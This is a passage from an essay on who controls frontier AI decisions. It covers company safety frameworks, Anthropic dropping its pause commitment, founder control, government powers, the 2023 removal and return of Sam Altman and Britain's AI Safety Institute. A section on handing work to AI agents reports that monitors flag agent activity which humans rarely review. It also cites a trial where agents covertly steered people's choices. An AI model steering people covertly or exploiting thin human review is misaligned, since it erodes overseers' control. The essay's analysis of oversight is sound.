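| Meta | the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | the board, which has general oversight | the director, under the Chief AI Officer |
| xAI | unclear | Elon Musk, who controls the parent company | the company |

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is a member of staff, normally decide whether to go ahead, and the board and the trust learn of the decision afterwards. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models posing similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

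When several people must all approve a release, any one of them can stop it. If the release goes ahead, each approval passes Greenstein's first test, because the release depended on it. The people who approved it may still fail the second test, if anyone else in their posts would have done the same.

OpenAI's executives can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The company did not name the group's members when it published the current framework in April 2025, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. The board committee has more power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's restructuring, explains that the committee can require precautions up to and including halting a release. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had twice formally requested a delay. The committee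 therefore uses its position, but a request that executives accept doesn't show what would happen if they refused.

Meta's rules are inconsistent. One passage lets either the Chief AI Officer or the director approve a model, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Chief AI Officer is Alexandr Wang (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*), and he supervises the director. When employees report a breach of the framework, their reports go to these same two officials and an internal governance team. At Anthropic, a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must be able to reach a board member.

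Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, for its most dangerous capabilities. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve the safety case before general release. That phrase leaves unclear whether Demis Hassabis, a committee or someone higher up at Google makes the final decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, calls the update's new governance section thin.

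### Anthropic removes its commitment to pause

A policy only loosely binds leaders who can change it. In its first framework, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development if its models became dangerously capable before adequate safeguards were ready. It removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a report in TIME. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

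The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, or if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures. Anthropic's leaders judge whether either condition holds.

The old commitment was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if others were more reckless. In 2023 the footnote applied only in an extreme emergency. The second version extended it to any rival about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They describe three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the footnote, or drop it openly. They prefer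 the third, partly because relying on the footnote would give Anthropic a motive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

Other leaders might also have dropped the promise, since OpenAI's had already loosened theirs. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one, having earlier ruled out anything above medium risk. Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do when it judges whether a risk is acceptable. Similar changes under different leaders support a structural explanation, but not conclusively, because companies copy one another and Anthropic kept its commitment for ten months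 after OpenAI's change. Different leaders might have kept it longer, or dropped it without the regular public risk reports that Anthropic promised in its place.

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, written before the 2026 policy rewrite, questioned what a commitment means if a company can walk it back. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic couldn't simply update the policy at any time because it had a defined process, but that process began with the chief executive and ended with the board. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that a board member contrasted the new policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Unlike Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast and refused to release him when he heard the Sirens, Anthropic's leaders could release themselves from their commitments.

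In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought it appropriate. The February change had therefore removed an obligation to pause but not the power to do so, so any future pause would depend more on the people in charge.

### Control through ownership

Shareholders rarely vote on whether to release a model, but they elect the directors, who can replace the chief executive. A founder who is chief executive and holds most of the votes therefore has little reason to fear dismissal.

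Mark Zuckerberg has this protection at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, compared with one vote for an ordinary share. He owns roughly 13% of the company but holds roughly 60% of the votes. Meta's framework gives Wang the decision on a release, but Zuckerberg, as chief executive, can replace Wang, and the other shareholders can't outvote Zuckerberg.

Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, which has owned it since February 2026. He is SpaceX's chief executive and holds most of its shareholder votes. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has no comparable control over DeepMind, because Google owns it. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet.

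Anthropic gives its Long-Term Benefit Trust a say in choosing the company's directors. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic set up the trust with five trustees and tried to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Anthropic's 2023 plan was for the trust to elect a majority of the board within four years.

A board chosen mainly by the trust could dismiss Amodei, so he would have less protection than Zuckerberg. But the trustees can only advise on changes to Anthropic's safety policy. Their strongest influence is through choosing board members, which works more slowly than a veto would.

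### Does control by one person make policy more variable?

A founder who answers to nobody can act on an unusual opinion, while a board or committee tends to settle near the middle of its members' views. If so, the most reckless and the most cautious companies are both likely to be under one person's control. Mukunda's theory of unfiltered leaders is consistent with this, as is the finding that economic growth changed more after the deaths of autocrats than after the deaths of democratic leaders.

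Suppose one leader in ten would release a model that the other nine would hold back. A company run by a single leader, picked at random, has a 10% chance of releasing it. If three randomly picked leaders decide by majority vote, and their views are independent, the chance is 2.8%. With five companies, the chance that at least one releases such a model is 41% if each has a single leader and 13% if each has a three-person committee.

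Suppose instead that one leader in ten is unusually cautious and would hold back a model that the rest would release. Single control again makes the unusual choice more likely at any one company, at 10% compared with 2.8%. But the other four companies can still release their models, and the chance that five single leaders would all hold back is 0.001%. So more variation is dangerous on balance when a single release can do the damage.

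The conclusion can reverse when one company is far ahead of the rest. If ordinary executives would release a dangerous model under commercial pressure, a committee of them will almost certainly release it too. An unusual leader might decide differently, and with no close rival, that decision could determine the outcome. How much variation among leaders helps depends on how dangerous the usual choice is and how many companies can make it.

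Committees also reduce variation less than this arithmetic suggests, because their members influence one another and often owe their seats to the same person. If all three members always agreed, the committee would vary as much as a single leader. Musk's choices about Grok, xAI's chatbot, show what one owner can do, but the evidence from AI companies is thin because it covers only Meta and xAI. Founders who insist on keeping control may also be bolder than average, which would make founder-led companies take more risks on average without necessarily making them vary more.

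### What government officials can decide alone

Governments have no equivalent of a safety framework, so an official's powers come from general laws and, in Europe, from one written for AI.

| Official or body | What it can decide | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| US president | orders to federal agencies on buying, testing and using AI, and the use of emergency powers that Congress has granted | courts, or Congress by passing a law |
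| US commerce secretary | which advanced chips need an export licence, and who gets one | the president |
| US defence secretary | which AI companies receive defence contracts, and whether to exclude one as a supply-chain risk | the president and the courts |
| Governor of California | whether to sign or veto a state bill | two-thirds of both houses of the legislature |
| European Commission | fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | EU courts |
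| Chinese leadership | national policy, and orders through regulators to change or withdraw an AI service | no independent court or legislature |

An American president can act quickly on AI, but a successor can quickly undo those actions. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The president can dismiss the commerce and defence secretaries at will, so it is often hard to tell whether an announcement reflects the secretary's decision or the president's. When a secretary and the president want the same thing, replacing the secretary alone would probably change little.

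A governor's veto is easier to attribute to an individual, since one person signs the bill or returns it. The legislature can override a veto, but California's has not done so for more than four decades.

The European Commission's 27 commissioners make its decisions collectively. Its president can set priorities but can't fine a company alone, and changing the AI Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. In China, Xi Jinping heads a small group of party leaders who face few formal checks. Outsiders rarely learn what the other leaders wanted, so even where Xi has the final say, it is hard to tell whether someone else in his position would have decided differently.

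Companies' own frameworks have also begun to gain some legal force. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that they can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking it, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. The law strengthens a promise only while the company keeps it in its policy, and a company can still rewrite the policy first, as Anthropic did.

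Two bills before the US Congress would give individual officials more direct power. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give emergency authority to the secretary of homeland security (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). If Congress passed either, one cabinet member's judgement could matter a great deal in a crisis.

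### Researchers and their employers

Staff without formal authority may still have influence. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist argued in early 2025 that people pay too much attention to chief executives and too little to researchers. An AI specialist had told the writer that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. Some earned $5 million or more a year, and companies would struggle to replace them. Employees have used this leverage to oppose military contracts and demand protection for whistleblowers. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, staff threatened to leave together, and he returned. Researchers can also start rival companies, as the founders of Anthropic did.

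According to the same essay, however, perhaps no employee could stop a release alone. Executives control the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars that a training run can cost, and someone with similar ideas often replaces a researcher who resigns. Researchers' scarcity therefore gives them the most power when many act together.

A few people acting by themselves have less protection, though some companies promise them a little. In its policy, Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report breaches of the policy, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Meta promises in its framework to protect employees who report breaches in good faith. But a company could dismiss three safety researchers and say that they mishandled confidential information, while the researchers say that it is punishing them for raising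 concerns with an outside evaluator.

Depending on whose account is right, the company either enforced a rule that most employers have in some form or punished the researchers for doing work that outside oversight depends on. Outsiders would struggle to tell which, because they would need to know what the three shared and what their managers had allowed. In either case, a large company could probably manage without three specialists, but it would find it much harder to survive a walkout by hundreds of staff or the loss of the few people who know how to train its next model.

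Executives can also reorganise the teams that safety rules depend on. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it. The reorganisation may have left the work intact, but it shows that a post named in a company's safety rules is a safeguard only as long as executives choose to keep it.

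### Decisions passed to AI agents

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do much of the work these decisions depend on. Pistillo and colleagues, at the safety organisation Apollo Research, divide what people hand over to agents into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. They divide decisions into setting the direction of research and authorising steps that would be harmful or hard to reverse if wrong, such as an expensive training run or a release.

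The first two parts of the handover are well advanced. Agents write more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. The company's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another two and a half hours.

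People still authorise the most consequential steps. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" covers tasks that Claude mostly completes by itself while people supervise, correct and approve the results. The increase shows that people make fewer of the small decisions along the way, but not that Claude approves releases. Pistillo and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a sign that decisions about safety and release are passing to agents.

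A person can keep the authority to decide but stop exercising any judgement. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. That figure doesn't show how many would have chosen it unaided. Still, if a chief executive approves whatever AI agents recommend, replacing that executive with another who does the same would not change the decisions. The choice of which model to rely on, and how to train it, would then matter more than the choice of executive.

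Pistillo and colleagues propose a way to test how well human approval works. Companies would list the decisions they reserve for people, mix deliberately flawed proposals into the agents' recommendations, and publish the share of these that people reject. They would also report every reserved decision that an agent made anyway. Anthropic has said it is considering mandatory human approval for certain decisions, but by November 2026 it had not said which ones.

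## OpenAI's board removes Sam Altman in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors had the legal authority to do this, and nobody at the company could overrule them. Five days later Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion from a charity into a business. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the company and its largest investor, Microsoft. At the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, most of the main participants in the crisis testified under oath, and lawyers produced text messages from the days when it happened. This evidence is much better than the evidence about submarine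 B-59, for which historians depend on memories recorded decades later. But the witnesses had interests to protect. Musk owns a competitor, Altman's job was at stake, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, held a stake in the company worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

### The board and its case against Altman

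In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit with a safety mission, and its board controlled a for-profit arm that developed its software (Fortune, 2025). A nonprofit has no owners who can vote out its directors. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that such a board may properly fire a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission (Piedmont Exedra).

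The board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner did not. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He said under oath that removal wasn't feasible until several other directors had left and most of those remaining were not obviously friendly to Altman. A majority required four votes, and exactly four directors eventually voted for dismissal, so any one of them could have prevented it.

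Sutskever prepared a 52-page memo at the request of the three outside directors. He opened it by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining executives and of setting them against one another. He sent it only to those three directors, by disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would find a way to end them.

Most of Sutskever's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Murati had already criticised Altman to his face. Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that she complained of constant panic and shifting priorities in a September 2022 document. Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever told the directors had added materially to the directors' own concerns.

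Parts of the memo were second-hand. For example, Sutskever wrote that Altman had lost an earlier job, running the start-up incubator Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from another executive, and he didn't check it with that executive. He suggested that the directors talk to several people, but he didn't know whether anyone had. He had also believed he knew Altman's position on whether the GPT-4 Turbo model should go through a safety review. By 2025 he said he had known this only second-hand, and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

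The directors also had their own experience of Altman. McCauley testified about resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff, and said the board doubted it could trust what Altman told it. Toner said there was no single cause. Shortly after the crisis, she told the *Wall Street Journal* that the dismissal "wasn't about AI safety, it was about a lack of trust", as Fortune (2023) reported. Safety and trust are connected, because outside directors can judge whether a company is being careful only if its executives give them accurate information. Still, the board was not trying to stop a particular model it considered dangerous.

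### From dismissal to return

On Thursday 16 November, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed the document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. The next day, they announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, without giving an example. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company in protest.

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wanted to know what Altman had done, but testified that he couldn't get a straight answer. By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the paperwork for a new company that could employ Altman's team, according to Luciano-Adams (2026) in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*.

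That weekend the directors also spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, but that the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

The directors needed Murati to persuade the staff, but she did not. In Toner's account, Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could make Altman's removal look legitimate, and she never told her team that her own complaints had contributed to it. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner testified, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear, and said publicly that they stood by their decision to remove Altman. Meanwhile, Murati was texting Altman about how he might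 return.

On Monday morning Nadella announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join Microsoft to lead a new research team (Fortune, 2023). He later testified that taking on Altman's team could have cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. More than 750 employees, the vast majority of the company, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, with Murati as the first signatory.

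Sutskever signed too, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and didn't know at first about Microsoft's plan. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal, and when they threatened to leave, he concluded that the company might not survive. "I didn't want it to be destroyed," he told the court, as quoted in WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

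Late on Tuesday the two sides settled. Altman returned as chief executive, and McCauley, Sutskever and Toner gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman agreed to an internal investigation, according to Fortune (2023). In March 2024 OpenAI announced the investigators' finding that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

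### What the witnesses dispute

The witnesses largely agree about the sequence of events, including the vote, Murati's screenshots and Microsoft's offer, but they disagree about Altman's honesty and what Microsoft wanted.

According to The Standard, Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who said Altman had misled or lied to people. When Murati was asked whether she had thought Altman was honest by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered, "Not always."

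Altman testified that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that he blamed the dismissal on miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, and refused to concede that the directors had fired him for lying. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that he said he had not been trying to deceive the board and called its action an "incredible betrayal". Asked whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had always seemed honest in their direct dealings, and Taylor said that Altman had been forthright with the new board.

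The eight witnesses against Altman are not all independent. Sutskever relied heavily on Murati, and the outside directors relied partly on both. But Murati, McCauley and Toner also described their own dealings with Altman, and his general denials do not rebut those accounts. Taylor's praise concerns a later period, when Altman had good reason to be careful with his directors. The testimony is strong evidence that the directors had grounds to distrust Altman, but weaker evidence for each alleged lie, because the directors didn't investigate the accusations before they acted.

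McCauley thought Nadella wanted the old leadership back, while Nadella denied demanding it, according to People Matters. Nadella said he offered the jobs because employees were about to leave en masse and he didn't want other companies to recruit them. Both accounts may be true, since Nadella could have wanted Altman back without demanding it. The offer strengthened Altman's position whatever Nadella intended.

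Who chose the new board is also disputed. Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors, and GeekWire reported that he objected to two of them, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Nadella said these were suggestions that the board was free to ignore, and Taylor testified that the outgoing directors made the appointments. Musk's lawyers argued that Microsoft had in effect picked the board of a charity. The outgoing directors had the final vote, but they were bargaining with people who could leave the company without staff.

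### Why formal authority was not enough

One interpretation of the crisis is that OpenAI's situation mattered more than the individuals involved. The directors could choose the chief executive, but they could not make employees stay or investors keep funding the company, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power. Any board in this position would have struggled to dismiss a popular chief executive, and almost anyone running Microsoft would have tried to protect a $13 billion investment.

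Before Microsoft's offer, the directors could hope that most of the staff who threatened to leave would stay after all or scatter among several companies. The offer let the staff continue much the same work together at Microsoft, which had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology and no nonprofit board above it. If the directors had still refused to reinstate Altman, they would have lost their oversight of him without slowing his work. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" about how to pursue the mission and made the threat to leave more credible.

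The personal explanation is that a handful of people prepared badly. Sutskever, one of them, said that the board rushed because it was inexperienced, and that its legal advice was poor. The directors could have commissioned an investigation before dismissing Altman, as their successors did afterwards, or questioned the people Sutskever had named. They could also have secured Murati's public support before making her interim chief executive, or prepared an explanation for Nadella. They needed no one else's permission to do any of this, though a wider inquiry risked alerting Altman and giving him time to organise against them.

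It is easier than usual to judge whether other directors would have dismissed Altman, because Sutskever compared the board with its earlier membership. He thought the removal would have been impossible while the departed directors were still there. If he was right, the dismissal depended on who happened to hold the seats in November 2023, and it passes the test of actor dispensability.

The reversal depended less on the individual directors. But the staff's shares, Microsoft's investment and Altman's popularity all existed before the vote, and a board that had taken them into account would have prepared more thoroughly or kept Altman. These structural pressures explain why a poorly prepared dismissal failed, but a better-prepared one might have succeeded.

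### Three ways it might have gone differently

Sutskever was one of four directors left after Altman and Brockman lost their board seats, and the other three could outvote him. When he changed his mind about removing Altman, he therefore could not bring him back alone, but he could affect how long the others held out.

Murati's messages suggest that it did. At about 2:30 on Monday morning she told Altman that things looked "very bad". Later that morning she told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that the board was close to resigning, and mentioned that Sutskever had signed the staff letter. Yet the directors held out for more than another day. Altman had also decided on Sunday evening to join Microsoft, according to a statement he gave to Microsoft (2023), and that threat therefore existed before Sutskever changed sides.

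If Sutskever had stood by the dismissal, some researchers might have stayed with him, but nobody knows how many. He could probably have delayed the settlement or won the board better terms. It is less likely that he could have kept Altman out of OpenAI without losing most of its staff.

The directors' failure to explain their decision fully on the first day plainly hurt them. Nadella said he never got clarity about the alleged lack of candour, and employees complained in their letter about how the dismissal was handled. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Staff heard this version, and the directors told them almost nothing to counter it.

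A detailed statement would have exposed Murati as a source, and Altman could have attacked its unchecked second-hand claims. Lawsuits were also a concern. Altman mentioned possible "crazy lawsuits" against himself in a text to Murati, and Toner said afterwards that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her, according to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023).

Murati's behaviour suggests that information alone would not have been enough. She had supplied much of the material, and she told Altman that the directors had explained all their reasons to her, but she still worked for his return. A statement would have been far more persuasive if she had publicly confirmed the parts she had witnessed. Of the three changes considered here, an explanation with her support had the best chance of keeping Altman out, because it might have divided the staff before they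 signed anything.

**Key employees owned shares whose value depended on the outcome.** When the board removed Altman, investors were negotiating to buy existing shares at a valuation of $86 billion, Fortune (2023) reported. The dismissal endangered that sale, in which SemiAnalysis estimated that key employees each held $10 million or more. An employee with $10 million of shares to sell who thought the chance of completing the sale had fallen from 90% to 40% would have expected to receive $5 million less from it.

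This gave employees a strong motive to want Altman back, but it is hard to separate from other motives. They may have admired Altman, resented the board's secrecy or feared for their projects. Checking whether employees with large holdings were more likely to sign would reveal little, because nearly everyone signed. Microsoft's job offers also made signing less risky. Sutskever helped start the dismissal despite having a large holding, which he said under oath he wasn't worried about losing.

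Imagining that OpenAI never gave its staff a financial stake breaks the rule that the rest of the imagined world must fit the change. Ruwitch (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* that the founders had decided years earlier that they needed a for-profit company to attract talent and money. Without one, OpenAI would have had different employees and perhaps no product worth fighting over. A smaller change is to suppose that the share sale closed in October, so that employees already had some of their money. Fewer might then have signed the employees' letter, though most would still have held other shares and could have preferred Altman anyway.

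### What lasted

Altman's absence was too short to affect OpenAI's products much, but the change of board lasted longer. Altman had insisted on a new board that "would work with me" as a condition of his return. Nadella testified that he had suggested mostly general business leaders for the board because he didn't think safety was the challenge. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, told the court that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

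By 2026 Altman was chief executive of both the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company it oversees. When asked in court whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line, he eventually said he had no present intention of doing so. The other directors can still dismiss him, and a board committee can now halt a release, but anyone considering a dismissal knows that he returned within days of his removal in 2023.

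Microsoft gave up its brief formal role on the board in July 2024 as regulators paid closer attention, according to Bass (2024) in *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny*.

Several leading safety staff left in 2024. Metz (2024) reported in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that Sutskever announced his departure in May. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him, resigned the same week. OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had worked on the safety of future models. Later that year it also dissolved the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). OpenAI offered the team's members other jobs, but Campbell saw no opening for the work she wanted to do and left.

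Sutskever's departure is the most clearly linked to the crisis, since his relations with Altman and Brockman never recovered, but he said he left because he had a new research idea that suited a new company. Campbell described a gradual shift from research towards commercial products. This shift had begun before the dismissal and might have displaced the safety teams anyway. The crisis probably sped it up by removing the directors and the senior scientist most likely to resist it.

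Until OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025, its agreements with investors capped their returns. Investors now hold ordinary equity, and Microsoft's returns have no cap. Microsoft owns 27% of the company and the nonprofit owns 26%. The nonprofit still controls the company through its board. OpenAI had planned to end that control, but abandoned the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

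Pressure to restructure predated the new directors. OpenAI's founders had discussed a for-profit company in 2017, and Sutskever told the court that without funding there would be no big computer. The directors who dismissed Altman might have demanded different terms, but they would not necessarily have blocked the restructuring. Schizer testified that, if the facts were as Musk's lawyers described them, the nonprofit had given up significant value in 2025 without properly assessing what it got in return. But he said the same about Microsoft's $10 billion investment of early 2023, when those earlier directors were already on the board.

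### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors had answered only the questions about the time limit and had not ruled on the allegations themselves. Musk said he would appeal.

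The winning lawyers described the result more broadly. Dechert (2026), which represented Microsoft, announced that the jury had found Altman, Brockman and OpenAI not liable. OpenAI's lawyers told The American Lawyer (2026) that their argument about timing largely overlapped with their defence on the merits, since both relied on evidence that Musk had known for years that OpenAI would need billions of dollars. The jury evidently accepted that Musk knew enough to have sued earlier, but that doesn't establish that OpenAI kept its promises or that Altman was honest with the board.

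A full ruling would not have settled the dispute over the dismissal either, because Musk's claims concerned a charity's assets and who had profited from them. The jury did not have to decide whether the four directors were right to distrust Altman, or whether they could have removed him successfully with more preparation.

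## Rishi Sunak's AI summit and Gavin Newsom's veto

OpenAI's directors had the authority to dismiss Sam Altman, but their decision lasted only five days. Decisions by heads of government usually take longer to undo. Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024, held the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023 and founded a government institute to test AI models. The institute has since continued under two more prime ministers and now has a bigger budget than he gave it. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have legally required AI developers to guard against catastrophes. Because of the veto, none of SB 1047 became law until exactly one year later, when Newsom signed a bill that contained about half of it.

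### How Britain came to test AI models

Sunak's advisers did much of the early work. In the spring of 2023 Matt Clifford, a technology investor with several government roles, helped design a task force for AI safety research, according to TIME. Officials modeled it on the task force that had obtained Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and the UK government gave it an initial £100 million. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

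In May 2023 Sunak met Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis at 10 Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that after a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He invited them to the summit and persuaded each to let the task force test new models before release, an agreement no other government had.

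Officials then had to work out what the companies had promised. The agreed wording was "early or priority access", and the government at first asked for the models' weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to copy a model. The companies refused, and officials privately admitted that they should never have asked. The two sides settled on tests through a chat interface, with the companies keeping no logs of what the testers typed. Sunak could get the chief executives to come and talk, but he had no law to make them hand anything over.

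The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Clifford described the results to MPs a week later, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). All 28 countries present, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. They also agreed to produce a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and South Korea and France agreed to host further summits. Nine companies promised to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks. None of this was binding, and Clifford conceded that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

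Sunak also announced that the task force would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. It had £100 million for two financial years, and the government said it would keep funding it at that level until the end of the decade.

### Would another prime minister have done the same?

The G7, the United Nations and the OECD were already discussing how to govern AI, and seven of the nine companies at Bletchley had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. During the summit, the United States announced its own safety institute, as IET reported. Even without Sunak, some government would therefore probably have started testing models within a year or two. The American announcement is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because officials in Washington had known about the summit for months and had a reason to bring something to it.

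Sunak also had ordinary political motives. Britain had left the European Union and was looking for a role in the world, and his party was far behind in the polls. O’Malley (2023), in *What did the bletchley ai summit actually achieve?*, calls the summit Sunak's "brainchild" and describes it as an attempt to make Britain a major player in AI and to secure a political legacy. Any prime minister in 2023 would have wanted a diplomatic success, so these motives don't explain why Sunak chose AI safety, which was not an obvious way to win back voters worried about prices and hospitals. Success wasn't assured either. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* notes that nobody could count on concrete announcements beforehand.

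The most plausible alternatives to Sunak as prime minister in October 2022 were his fellow Conservatives Boris Johnson and Penny Mordaunt. Johnson had warned about AI in a 2019 speech to the United Nations and invited other leaders to a technology summit in London, so he might well have held an AI summit too. The decision to invite China depended more on Sunak himself. Liz Truss, his predecessor, publicly urged him to withdraw the invitation, and he told the summit that people who had advised against inviting China were wrong (UK government, 2023).

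The testing team also depended heavily on Sunak, because it needed money, a chair with direct access to the prime minister, and agreements that he had personally asked the chief executives to make. Another Conservative could have hosted a similar meeting without setting up any of this. A Labour prime minister might have tried legislation, since Labour later promised binding rules for the few companies with the most powerful models. By January 2025, however, it had not put any before Parliament. Sunak had the majority to pass such a law but chose voluntary agreements. He still preferred them in late 2025, when he told Olson that the right thing was "not to regulate" (*ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, 2025).

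### The institute under Starmer and Burnham

Sunak lost the July 2024 general election in a landslide. Keir Starmer's Labour government kept the institute and gave it £240 million in 2025. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million, compared with £50 million a year under Sunak's original plan.

Starmer's government did change the institute's purpose. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech in Munich (ADS, *UK AI Security Institute established*, 2025). The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth insisted that its focus had been on security from the start, but Fortune (2025) pointed out that Sunak had also asked it to study effects on society and that the institute had invited grant applications on them. Clifford's evidence to Parliament in 2023 supports Fortune.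 He told MPs that bias was a safety risk, and that the institute had shown the summit a model giving less ambitious advice to people who seemed working class.

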